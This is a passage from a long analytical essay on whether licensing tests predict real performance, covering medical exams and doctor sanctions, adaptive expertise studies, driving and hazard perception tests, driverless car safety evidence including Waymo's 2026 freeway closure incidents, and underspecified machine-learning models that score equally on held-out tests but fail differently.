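A British study of conduct as well as skill, *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018), linked marks on five postgraduate exams with sanctions by the General Medical Council (GMC), the UK's medical regulator. Doctors take these exams to become general practitioners or hospital specialists, and the sanctions range from a warning to removal from the medical register. Between 17,000 and 38,000 doctors sat each exam, and 1% to 1.5% of them had a sanction on record.

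On average, the sanctioned doctors had scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower than the others on their first attempt. The odds of a sanction were about 12 times as high for a doctor at the 2.5th percentile of marks as for one at the 97.5th. The odds fell steadily over the whole range of marks.

The exams are worse at picking out individuals than the ratio of 12 suggests. Under the fitted model for the general practitioners' written exam, about 4% of doctors near the bottom and 0.4% of those near the top received a sanction during the study, so about 96% of the weakest scorers did not. In a random pair of one sanctioned and one unsanctioned doctor, the sanctioned one has the lower mark 65% to 71% of the time, depending on the exam, compared with 50% by chance.

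Marks on the practical exams, one of which uses actors as patients, predicted sanctions better than marks on the written ones. This is some evidence that a test closer to the work is a better basis for extrapolating to practice. Low marks mostly came before the sanctions, with a median gap of 4.6 years for the first of the hospital doctors' exams, so the stress of an investigation is unlikely to explain them. But the public register does not give detailed reasons for sanctions, so a doctor who repeatedly missed diagnoses counts the same as one who committed fraud. It is therefore hard to know how much of the link between marks and sanctions reflects medical skill.

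### What outcome data leave out

The GMC had earlier commissioned a systematic review of licensing exams. In *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016) found evidence on validity in only 24 of the 73 papers they examined. Scores correlated with some patient outcomes and with complaints, but nobody had shown that introducing an exam made patients safer, and no country had introduced one with a control group.

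Archer and colleagues also pointed out that candidates with high scores tend to get jobs in better hospitals, where their patients would do better anyway. The Pennsylvania researchers partly addressed this objection by giving each hospital its own baseline death rate in their model, but they had no data on staffing, the availability of specialists or the doctors' years in practice.

These studies also do not show whether the exam predicts anything about unusual patients. The researchers chose the five conditions in the Pennsylvania data partly because they are common. If a doctor never recognized an atypical heart attack, the patient may not be counted among the heart attack patients. Atypical patients who are counted are averaged with typical ones. Suppose that a fifth of the deaths were among patients whose illness looked unusual. The overall reduction of 6% could then mean 6% for everyone,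 or 7.5% for typical patients and nothing for the rest.

Labeling the atypical patients would not have helped much, because the data contain about 2.3 deaths per doctor, and only roughly one atypical death for every two doctors. Precision depends mainly on the number of deaths, so a confidence interval for the atypical patients alone would run from about a 17% reduction to a 6% increase. No outcome study seems to have measured the exam's predictive power separately for typical and atypical patients. The outcome data are consistent with the argument that mastery of routine cases carries over to unusual ones, but they would look much the same if it were false. To test the argument, researchers have to set up unfamiliar situations themselves, as the aviation researchers did.

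### Farmers, gardeners and abacus experts

The idea of adaptive expertise, which the crew of Flight 232 illustrated, comes from the Japanese psychologists Hatano and Inagaki. Their paper *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984, better known in its 1986 version) contrasted adaptive experts with routine experts, who are fast and accurate but struggle with new kinds of problem. One example is an amateur gardener who grows African violets in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control. The gardener can get good flowers for years by following the prescribed steps without understanding the plant, but the skill is useful only as long as the greenhouse works. A farmer who has grown rice through odd weather and plant diseases learns how the crop responds, and can deal with a bad year unlike the earlier ones.

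Routine expertise can still be remarkable. Hatano and colleagues found that the best abacus users could repeat 15 digits forward or backward because they had learned to picture the beads. Their memory span for letters or the names of fruits was the usual seven or so items.

Hatano and Inagaki say that people understand a skill if they can explain why it works, judge whether a variation of it would also work, or change it when conditions change. With little evidence at the time, they speculated that people are more likely to develop this understanding when the work varies and forces small adjustments. The Dutch experiment in which pilots gained from varied practice fits this idea well.

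### Letting candidates learn during the test

In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), the American psychologists John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that giving people a new problem and seeing who solves it is often too crude a way to tell adaptive experts from routine ones. They called this usual method "sequestered problem solving" because candidates, like jurors, are shut off from outside information. Candidates cannot consult books or colleagues, or try something and revise it. New teachers and doctors can do all of these things, and employers do not expect them to know everything on the first day. Bransford and Schwartz proposed also measuring "preparation for future learning", which is how well someone learns something new when these resources are available.

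To illustrate the difference, they and two colleagues asked fifth graders and college students to write a plan to save bald eagles from extinction, a subject none of the students had studied. Both groups did badly. None of the college students considered that young eagles might imprint on the people who fed them. The researchers then asked both groups what they would want to find out before making a plan. The fifth graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as how big they are and what they eat. The college students were much more likely to ask what ecosystem eagles need, what preys on them, and whether today's threats are the same as the original ones.

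Years of general education made no difference to the students' ability to plan by the first measure but a large difference by the second, which suggests that the college students had a capability that the closed test missed. The evidence is indirect, however, because Bransford and Schwartz did not let the students go on to study eagles and only inferred that better questions would lead to better learning.

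### The double-transfer experiment

Researchers can test the inference directly with a double-transfer design. They teach two groups in different ways, test them, give both the same new material to learn, and test them again. The first test measures how well people apply what they were taught, and the second measures how well the first lesson prepared them to learn more.

Mylopoulos and Woods (2014), in *Preparing medical students for future learning using basic science instruction*, used the design to study an old argument in medical schools about whether future doctors need to learn the biology behind diseases or only their signs. They randomly split 51 first- and second-year students at the University of Toronto into two groups. Both groups studied four broad types of neurological disease from narrated slides, for as long as they liked. One group read that damage to the upper motor neurons,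 nerve cells that regulate activity lower in the pathway, leaves other cells overactive and so makes the muscles stiffen. The other group read that such patients commonly have increased muscle tone, and got facts about who tends to have the disease instead of the mechanisms.

| Stage | Group taught mechanisms | Group taught signs only |
|---|---|---|
| Study four broad types of disease | Signs and their causes | Signs and who gets the disease |
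| Diagnose 16 patient cases | 65% correct | 62% correct |
| Study four new, more specific diseases | Signs only | Signs only |
| Diagnose 16 new patient cases | 72% correct | 63% correct |

The gap on the first test could easily be chance (p = 0.37). The gap on the second was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05), at 0.62 standard deviations, or about one and a half cases out of 16. Multiple-choice quizzes on the facts showed no significant difference at either stage, so the students taught mechanisms had not simply memorized more. Mylopoulos and Woods concluded that knowing the causes gave students a framework into which they could fit the new diseases, and that ordinary tests had hidden this benefit.

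The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. Mylopoulos and Woods should have had 48 students left after excluding three as outliers, but their statistics match a sample of 44. With so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.01 to 1.2 standard deviations, so the true advantage could be negligible or very large.

The second conclusion is weaker still. To show that the first test hid something, the researchers would have to show that the gap grew between the tests, which they did not test. The gap went from 3 percentage points to 9, but that increase would be within the range of chance unless each student's two scores were very closely related, which is unlikely with tests of only 16 cases.

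The experiment also lasted only one session of about two hours, and the new diseases were examples of the types that the students had just studied. Spinal cord compression, for instance, damages upper motor neurons. Mylopoulos and Woods acknowledged that the close match and the lack of delay probably helped. The experiment therefore tested transfer only to closely related diseases, and it cannot show whether the advantage would last until a doctor met an unfamiliar patient years later.

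### Later experiments

*Exploring cognitive integration of basic science and its effect on diagnostic reasoning* (Lisk, Agur and Woods, 2016) supports parts of the result. The researchers taught massage therapy students four easily confused hand conditions, with or without the causes. Among the 43 students analyzed, those who learned the causes diagnosed 73% of cases correctly right after the lesson, compared with 58% for the others. A week later, the scores were 65% and 46%. The group that learned the causes had also scored 9 points higher before the lesson, a difference that was not statistically significant but may explain part of the later gaps.

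The advantage therefore lasted at least a week. But in this experiment an ordinary test of the taught material showed the difference immediately, which does not fit the claim that such tests miss the value of learning mechanisms. Lisk and colleagues did not ask the students to learn new diseases, so their study is not a replication of the double-transfer experiment.

Studies of a different teaching method in pharmacy education have found the same pattern that Mylopoulos and Woods reported. In "productive failure", students struggle with a problem, and usually fail, before anyone teaches them the solution. According to the review *Adaptive Expertise in Undergraduate Pharmacy Education*, several studies found that beginning pharmacy students taught this way scored about the same as other students on acquiring and applying knowledge, but better on a test of future learning. Students do not seem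 to lose routine skill as a result. In advice to medical teachers, Mylopoulos (2020) cites studies in which students who had learned concepts did well both on routine procedures and on learning new ones.

*Toward ‘seeing’ critically*, a Toronto study, also reused the double-transfer design, with a second learning session a week later. It tested a lesson in critical reflection about the social causes of illness, so it does not show how long the benefit of learning disease mechanisms lasts. The most useful next study would be a larger repeat of the 2014 experiment with a delay of months, which does not seem to have been done.

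### Questionnaires in place of tests

Researchers and employers who want to measure adaptive expertise mostly use questionnaires. Hissink, Pelgrim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring adaptive expertise and adaptive performance in (becoming) healthcare professionals*, searched the literature and found 19 instruments, 12 of which rely on people rating themselves. A typical self-rating questionnaire has 10 to 40 statements about, for example, solving problems creatively or handling emergencies, and people mark their agreement on a five- or seven-point scale. The other seven instruments include supervisors' ratings, open-ended design problems, and colleagues' comments on a video of someone at work. None of the 19 gives people new material to learn and then tests them on it.

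Self-ratings dominate because they are easy to administer and score. Many of the questionnaires are also based on the Job Adaptability Inventory, which researchers developed in 2000, mainly for military jobs. It has strong evidence behind it, and later researchers could borrow its statements. But Hissink and colleagues rated the evidence for validity and reliability as limited for all three instruments closest to healthcare, two of which came out of biomedical engineering courses.

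Self-ratings can be useful for research or coaching, but they would not work as a credentialing test. A candidate whose license depends on the answer has a strong incentive to agree with "I stay calm in emergencies". Even an honest candidate may not know, since people who have faced only familiar conditions have little to base a rating on. A questionnaire can also be very reliable, meaning that people give the same answers twice, even if most of them are wrong about themselves.

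### Cases that change or mislead

Three doctors at Imperial College London, Jerjes, Chan and Majeed (2026), argue in *Are we assessing medical students' recall or readiness for practice?* that medical schools rely too much on questions with a single best answer, which reward students for drilling question banks. They would keep these questions, which are cheap and reliable and can test reasoning if written carefully, but add cases in which information is missing, the patient's condition changes, or the first pattern that comes to mind is wrong.

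In such a case, a senior student would give a working diagnosis and a level of confidence, name the information that would change the plan, and say when to call for help. Examiners would mark all of this, not only the final diagnosis. Jerjes and colleagues also want candidates to be able to look things up, as doctors do at work. They cite Britain's Prescribing Safety Assessment as evidence that a national test can include realistic prescribing decisions. Language models can now pass written medical exams, which strengthens their argument that the skill worth testing is checking information and using it safely. Their article is an opinion piece, and they have not tried the new cases on students.

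Wu and colleagues suggest a way to control how unfamiliar a task is. Students who have learned to design a study in nephrology could critique one from cardiology, which tests the same skill in a different subject. A harder test, given three to six months after the course, would change several things at once, for example by asking students to review a real grant application.

If every third case on an exam is misleading, students will learn to look for misleading cases, much as pilots in a scheduled check know that an engine is about to fail. Examiners can hide the misleading cases only by mixing them with many ordinary ones, but then the misleading cases count for few points in the total score.

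### Why licensing bodies keep the ordinary exam

No licensing body seems to have replaced its exam with a test of new learning, though some have added cases that change over time. In Step 3 of the USMLE, candidates order tests and drugs for computer-simulated patients, whose conditions change as simulated time passes. Since 2023, the nursing exam NCLEX has included case studies that unfold over several questions. Both exams also include conventional questions, and candidates can practice the case formats in advance. Neither kind of case requires candidates to learn about an unfamiliar disease during the exam.

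Low reliability is a large obstacle to using tests of new learning in licensing. A rough calculation suggests that only about a third of the variation in scores within each group on the Toronto experiment's second test reflected real differences between students, and that the rest was chance, because 16 cases are too few to measure one person well. To reach a reliability of 0.8, which is modest for a licensing exam, the test would need about 115 cases, and candidates would also need time to study the new diseases. This much chance variation is not a serious problem for researchers comparing the averages of two groups, but it could cause an individual student to fail.

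Tests of new learning would also have the usual problems with fairness and reused questions. A candidate who had worked on a neurology ward would have an advantage on a question about spinal cord compression, and even a question about a fictional disease would be new only the first time it was used.

The history of the USMLE's practical exam shows that cost can weaken support for this kind of test. The National Board of Medical Examiners introduced Step 2 Clinical Skills in 2004, and more than a third of the medical educators in one survey reported changing their school's teaching in response. But 16,000 people signed a petition to abolish the exam, partly because it was expensive and nobody had shown that it made patients safer. Its owners suspended it during the pandemic in 2020 and ended it permanently in 2021.

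A test of new learning would have to meet the same demand for evidence, but less evidence supports it. Researchers have linked ordinary exam scores to patients' deaths and sanctions against doctors, using data on many thousands of doctors and patients. Studies of preparation for future learning have mostly involved a few dozen students and a second test soon after the first. Exam boards could start closing this gap by trying out a short learning task among the unscored questions in their live exams. After ten years, they could check whether it predicted patients' deaths any better than the rest of the exam did.

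## Drivers and driverless cars: licensing for rare events

A driving test resembles the work it licenses more closely than a medical exam does, because the candidate drives a real car in real traffic. The British practical test lasts about 40 minutes, and a candidate fails for one serious fault or more than 15 minor ones. But the examiner almost never sees a crash, which is what the test is meant to prevent. British road safety groups commonly say that about one in five new drivers crashes within a year of passing. If a new driver covers 5,000 miles in that year at an average of 25 mph, the chance of a crash in any 40-minute drive is about 1 in 1,300.

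Driving examiners judge habits that should make crashes less likely, such as checking mirrors and keeping a safe distance. West and Hall (1998), in *Accident liability of novice drivers*, studied 809 young learners and found that instructors' ratings of their skill, and their hours of practice, predicted who would pass. The test therefore does measure the skill that instructors see, but it measures less of how people choose to drive when alone, since few candidates speed or check a phone beside an examiner. New drivers' crash rates are highest in the first months after the test and then fall steeply, so they are probably learning something in those months that the test did not require.

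### Hazards on film

New drivers lack the skill of noticing danger early, which psychologists call hazard perception. Great Britain added a test of it to the theory exam in November 2002. Candidates watch 14 short clips of a road, seen from the driver's seat, and click a mouse when they see a developing hazard, meaning something that would make the driver slow down or change direction. For example, a parked van becomes a developing hazard when it signals and starts to pull out.

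The clips contain 15 developing hazards, each with a scoring window that opens when the hazard starts to develop. A click early in the window earns five points, later clicks earn four down to one, and a click outside it earns none. Candidates who click constantly or in a rhythm get zero for the clip. Car drivers need 44 points out of 75, so a candidate who earns full points on nine hazards can miss the other six and still pass.

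A filmed hazard test can show every candidate several dangers in a few minutes, which no road test can do safely. But candidates know that every clip contains at least one hazard, so they are already looking for it, much like pilots who know which emergency is coming. The hazards are also ordinary, such as pedestrians stepping out and cars emerging from side roads, so the test measures how quickly someone recognizes a familiar kind of danger. Because candidates respond by clicking, it does not measure whether they would then brake or steer well.

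The hazard perception test was introduced during a large study of new drivers, which allowed a comparison. *Cohort II* (Wells et al., 2008) started with 42,851 learners and surveyed those who passed about their driving and crashes. Drivers who had taken the hazard perception test reported about 11% fewer crashes in their first year than those who had not. That figure counts only crashes on public roads, above low speed, for which the driver accepted some blame. The restriction makes sense because spotting hazards does little to prevent being hit from behind, but the reduction in all crashes was probably smaller.

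Wells and colleagues warn that the associations in their data are not necessarily causal. Drivers were not randomly assigned to the new test, and the two groups mostly learned at different times, so changes in roads, cars or teaching could explain part of the gap. The drivers also reported their own crashes, and the number who replied fell from more than 10,000 six months after their practical test to fewer than 2,000 after three years.

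Even if the test did prevent crashes, it may have done so by making candidates safer through practice rather than by keeping dangerous drivers off the road. Earlier British research had found that training could raise learners' hazard perception scores to about the level of experienced drivers. Safety gained through practice would benefit the public, but it would be weaker evidence that the score identifies who will crash.

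### How many miles would prove a car safe

A company can test driverless cars for far longer than 40 minutes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, calculated how many miles of testing it would take to show how safe the cars are. They compared the cars with human drivers in the United States, where about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven.

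Suppose a car has a small chance p of a fatal crash in any mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, the company needs a record so long that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of matching it. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is very small, n is about 3/p. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the company needs about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

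One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Showing that a car is safer than a human driver, not merely as safe, takes even more miles. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at hundreds of millions and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the kind of harm and the strength of the claim. More common events require far fewer miles. If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash is enough.

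The formula also holds only if the car stays the same and every mile is relevant to the claim. A safety researcher made this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a mailing list for system safety engineers. The researcher still found the calculation useful for exposing claims that rest on too little evidence, but thought a more realistic method would estimate how much the miles add to the confidence developers already have from their precautions.

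Relevance is the harder condition to meet. Suppose an unusual kind of accident scene occurs once in 500 million miles of city driving. A test of 275 million miles has about a 58% chance of missing it. This hardly matters while the cars stay in the same city, because even if the scene killed one person every time, it would add only 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles. But if the company then sends its cars somewhere such scenes occur every 10,000 miles, the test mileage no longer provides a useful limit on the death rate, because it included few or no such scenes.

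### Scenarios, safety cases and monitoring

Scenario testing gets around the scarcity of rare events by creating them. Engineers take one situation, such as a car cutting in, and vary the car's speed, its distance and the grip of the road. Ten values for each make 1,000 versions to run in a simulator. The engineers then stage some of them on a track to check that the simulator is realistic. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

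This is good evidence about dangers that human drivers have already faced. But records of human crashes are a poor guide to mistakes that only software would make, and a scenario library contains only what someone has seen or imagined.

Regulators therefore want more than a list of passed scenarios, and they increasingly rely on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case resembles the argument that Michael Kane wants exam makers to state and then challenge. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with setting a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

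The United Nations vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, use credible simulation tools, and show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor the vehicles in service and fit them with data recorders. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when the drafts went to the forum in March, the working group's Japanese co-chair said they relied more on these measures than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

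The forum adopted two parallel texts: a UN Regulation and a technical regulation, which countries must write into their own law, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. WAM expected the rules to take effect within about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. Each date probably applies to a different text.

California licenses driverless cars through its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues separate permits for testing and deployment. On April 28, 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the DMV adopted rules that let it impose targeted restrictions on a fleet and let police cite the company for its cars' traffic violations. Unlike an ordinary driver's license, a permit can be restricted for one kind of road and remain valid on others, as the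 DMV did in November.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director named construction and police activity among the things that can differ on freeways. The situation that later caused trouble was therefore one the company had foreseen, unlike the loss of all hydraulic power on the DC-10.

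The cars nevertheless kept driving into closed lanes.

| 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six incidents in Phoenix, in which cars passed ramp closure signs | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo stopped freeway rides, then recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update |
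| October 1 to November 6 | Eight incidents | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11 |
| November 9 | Three more incidents | Waymo had stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide by November 11 and filed another recall on November 19 |

Waymo described the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Waymo wrote that in the May incidents, the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The update was meant to correct both problems. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25, and passengers could ride on freeways again from late July.

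The autumn counts come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety".

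The November recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A second recall, issued the same day, concerns police hand signals. In May, a Waymo stopped at an intersection when an officer signaled it to, but after passing traffic hid the officer, the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. Waymo has corrected that fault, but as of November 20 it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

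### How both claims can be true

A week after the ban, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported it alongside Waymo's own safety figures. In 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its published rates imply about 183 such crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers.

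Independent work supports the same conclusion. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes and found that in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

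The figures and the ban mostly concern different roads. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles to compare separately. The institute's study has the same gap, and Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that half of the Waymo crashes in the study happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo's record is strong evidence about city streets in a few mostly warm cities, but its miles do not support extending that evidence to freeways.

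The ban also concerns a danger that does not show up in injury counts until someone is hurt. According to Waymo, the closure incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to its injury total even if the comparison included freeways. If each of the eleven autumn incidents had caused an injury, the total would rise from 183 to 194, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. A weakness in one situation barely changes an average over hundreds of millions of miles, even if it puts road workers in serious danger.

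Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's cars change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo replies that its mileage has grown so fast that recent driving dominates the total, and that splitting the data by software version would leave too little for reliable statistics. Shared software also means that cars can fail together, whereas a person who misreads a line of cones is only one driver. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes on the same day in May.

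The DMV's ban shows that Waymo's cars kept entering construction closures after the company had tried to fix the problem, but not that they handle closures worse than human drivers do. People also drive into work zones, and nobody seems to count how often they do so without a crash.

### What monitoring can carry

Kalra and Paddock concluded that it may be impossible to establish a driverless car's reliability with certainty before the public uses it, and that rules should be able to change as the technology does. On this view, a regulator should grant a narrow permit, monitor the cars in use, and widen or restrict the permit based on the evidence. The monitoring then covers situations that nobody tested. Waymo cites RAND research suggesting that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

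The freeway case partly supports this view. Waymo and the DMV found a hidden weakness, and the DMV removed the cars from the roads where it mattered, while the city service continued to give more than half a million rides a week. But monitoring exposed the weakness in April, and the cars were still entering closures in November. Waymo also recalled about 3,000 vehicles for passing stopped school buses, but most of the violations that led federal investigators to open a new inquiry happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Each software fix in effect creates a new driver that needs testing, and Waymo itself decides when that driver has passed.

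Monitoring also depends on what companies have to report. The federal government requires reports of crashes, but this does not cover a car that enters a closure and hits nothing. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out that companies do not have to report their mileage either, so researchers usually cannot calculate a crash rate. The insurance institute's researchers also discarded about a quarter of the crash reports because they were duplicates, concerned incidents off public roads or did not describe real crashes. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but Hatlestad (2026) objects in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that the company does not publish data on where and how long its cars stop in traffic.

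Hatlestad, a climate campaigner in San Diego, sides with San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, whose demand is "Prove it before you deploy it." Requiring proof about every rare event would keep driverless cars off the road for decades. The demand is much more reasonable for a known situation such as a construction closure, because a company can count encounters instead of miles. By the same formula, encountering about 3,000 closures in a row without entering one would show with 95% confidence that the cars enter fewer than one in 1,000.

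Waymo could collect such a record without carrying passengers, because it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel who can take over before a car reaches the workers. The DMV has said it will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That evidence would need to cover closures with many different layouts, signs and lighting conditions, because 3,000 passes through similar closures would be weak evidence of how the cars would handle an unusual one.

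## Machine-learning models with equal test scores and different failures

All Waymo cars run the same software, so a weakness in one car is a weakness in the whole fleet. But developers of other machine-learning systems can train a system twice in the same way, on the same data, and get two models that have equal test scores but fail in different situations.

### The held-out test

A machine-learning model is a program with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer changes the parameters until the program's answers fit a large set of examples. A model could fit the examples by memorizing them, so developers set some aside before training and score the finished model on those, which is called a held-out test. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, held-out tests have been the standard way to measure progress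 in AI since DARPA, the US defense research agency, adopted them in the late 1980s.

The held-out test became the standard credential because it is easy to run, objective and statistically sound. If a model gets 90% of 10,000 held-out examples right, its accuracy on further examples from the same source is almost certainly between 89% and 91%. Few licensing exams support such a precise claim. But developers pick the held-out examples at random from the same collection as the training data, so the test covers only familiar conditions. In Michael Kane's four-step argument, it strongly supports the generalization step but provides no support for the extrapolation step.

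In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same score on held-out test data. Developers usually treat such models as interchangeable, although they may behave very differently on other data.

### Two epidemics with the same first weeks

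The problem appears even in a forecasting model with only two parameters. One, β, is the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start of an epidemic. The other, D, is the number of days that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, because new infections add to it and recoveries subtract from it. Early case counts are enough to estimate β − 1/D, but not β and D separately. The table compares two invented diseases.

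| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People infected per case per day (β) | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Days infectious (D) | 10 | 1 |
| Early growth rate per day (β − 1/D) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People each early case infects in total (β × D) | 3 | 1.2 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 30% | 1.5% |

Both epidemics double about every three and a half days at first, so both fit the same early case counts. In a city of a million people, one peaks at about 300,000 infected and the other at about 15,000. If a forecaster held out a random fifth of the early days and tested both pairs of numbers on them, both would pass with the same score.

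D'Amour and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind. Their forecasting model had exactly the right form, because they had generated the data from it. The forecast still depended on the arbitrary value of D at which the computer began its search. Epidemiologists solve the problem with outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

### Fifty copies of one model

An image classifier has millions of parameters, and many different settings of them can fit the same photographs about equally well. The setting that training produces depends partly on the random seed, a number that determines the parameters' starting values and other random choices in training. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. The copies differed only in their seeds. They also made 30 copies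 of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection. These copies differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning, the last stage of training.

| Test | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies, in points) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation between copies, in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
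| The same photographs with changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| The same photographs, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| The same photographs with changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet: objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet copies' scores differed more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on the held-out test, and a copy's held-out score was almost no help in predicting its rank on the pixelated photographs. But the seed accounts for only a few points of difference, while the average copy lost 56 points, so most of the loss came from a weakness that all the copies shared.

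The ResNet copies were almost equally accurate on the ObjectNet photographs, but a typical pair gave different answers to 51% of them, compared with 25% of the held-out photographs of the same kinds of object.

D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning, but the choice of copy could affect who gets treatment. Developers want to use such models in clinics with too few eye doctors, and these clinics may use different cameras. The researchers tested the copies on 3,712 ordinary held-out images and 287 images from a camera type missing from the training data.

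The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera, by a margin that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The researchers also compared two copies' risk estimates with how often patients had the disease. The copies were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the fifth. A clinic that referred every patient above a fixed risk could therefore refer different people depending on which copy it used. With only 287 images from one camera, though, the experiment can't show how large such differences usually are.

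### Why the held-out test misses it

Many rules give the right answers on the familiar data, and a held-out test checks only the answers. Suppose that every sick patient in a data set has both a damaged blood vessel and a slightly yellow image, and no healthy patient has either. A rule based on the vessel and a rule based on the color will both score 100%. The two rules will give different answers only when the signs no longer occur together, as can happen with a camera that records colors differently.

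Some failures on new data have a different cause. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons use to mark suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctor's judgment, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse on the held-out test, and any well-trained copy would have learned to use it. With an underspecified procedure, a better rule may score as well as a worse one, so developers can in principle get the better rule without losing accuracy, if they find a way to favor it.

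D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a specific requirement on inputs that the examiner has chosen for the purpose. They describe several kinds:

- A stratified test scores subgroups separately. Ten copies of a model for skin conditions differed more in their accuracy on some skin types than in their overall accuracy. For one type, with 798 images, the extra variation was probably more than chance, but the researchers call this result exploratory.
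- A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, like the new camera. In another shifted test, the researchers built 1,000 simple predictors of eye pressure from the genes of mostly British people. A predictor's score on other British people was only weakly related to its score on people of other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135).
- A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and compares the answers. The researchers compared how similar a language model rated "a doctor is walking" to the same sentence about a woman and about a man. Across 100 versions of the model, these ratings tracked the real share of women in each profession with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. The versions' ordinary held-out scores all lay between 0.87 and 0.90.

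Stress tests can find weaknesses that the held-out test misses, but only if somebody has thought of the requirement to test. Scenario libraries for driverless cars have the same limitation.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) is much more favorable to ordinary tests. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and scored each on held-out data and on data from a different source. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models usually fell close to a single line.

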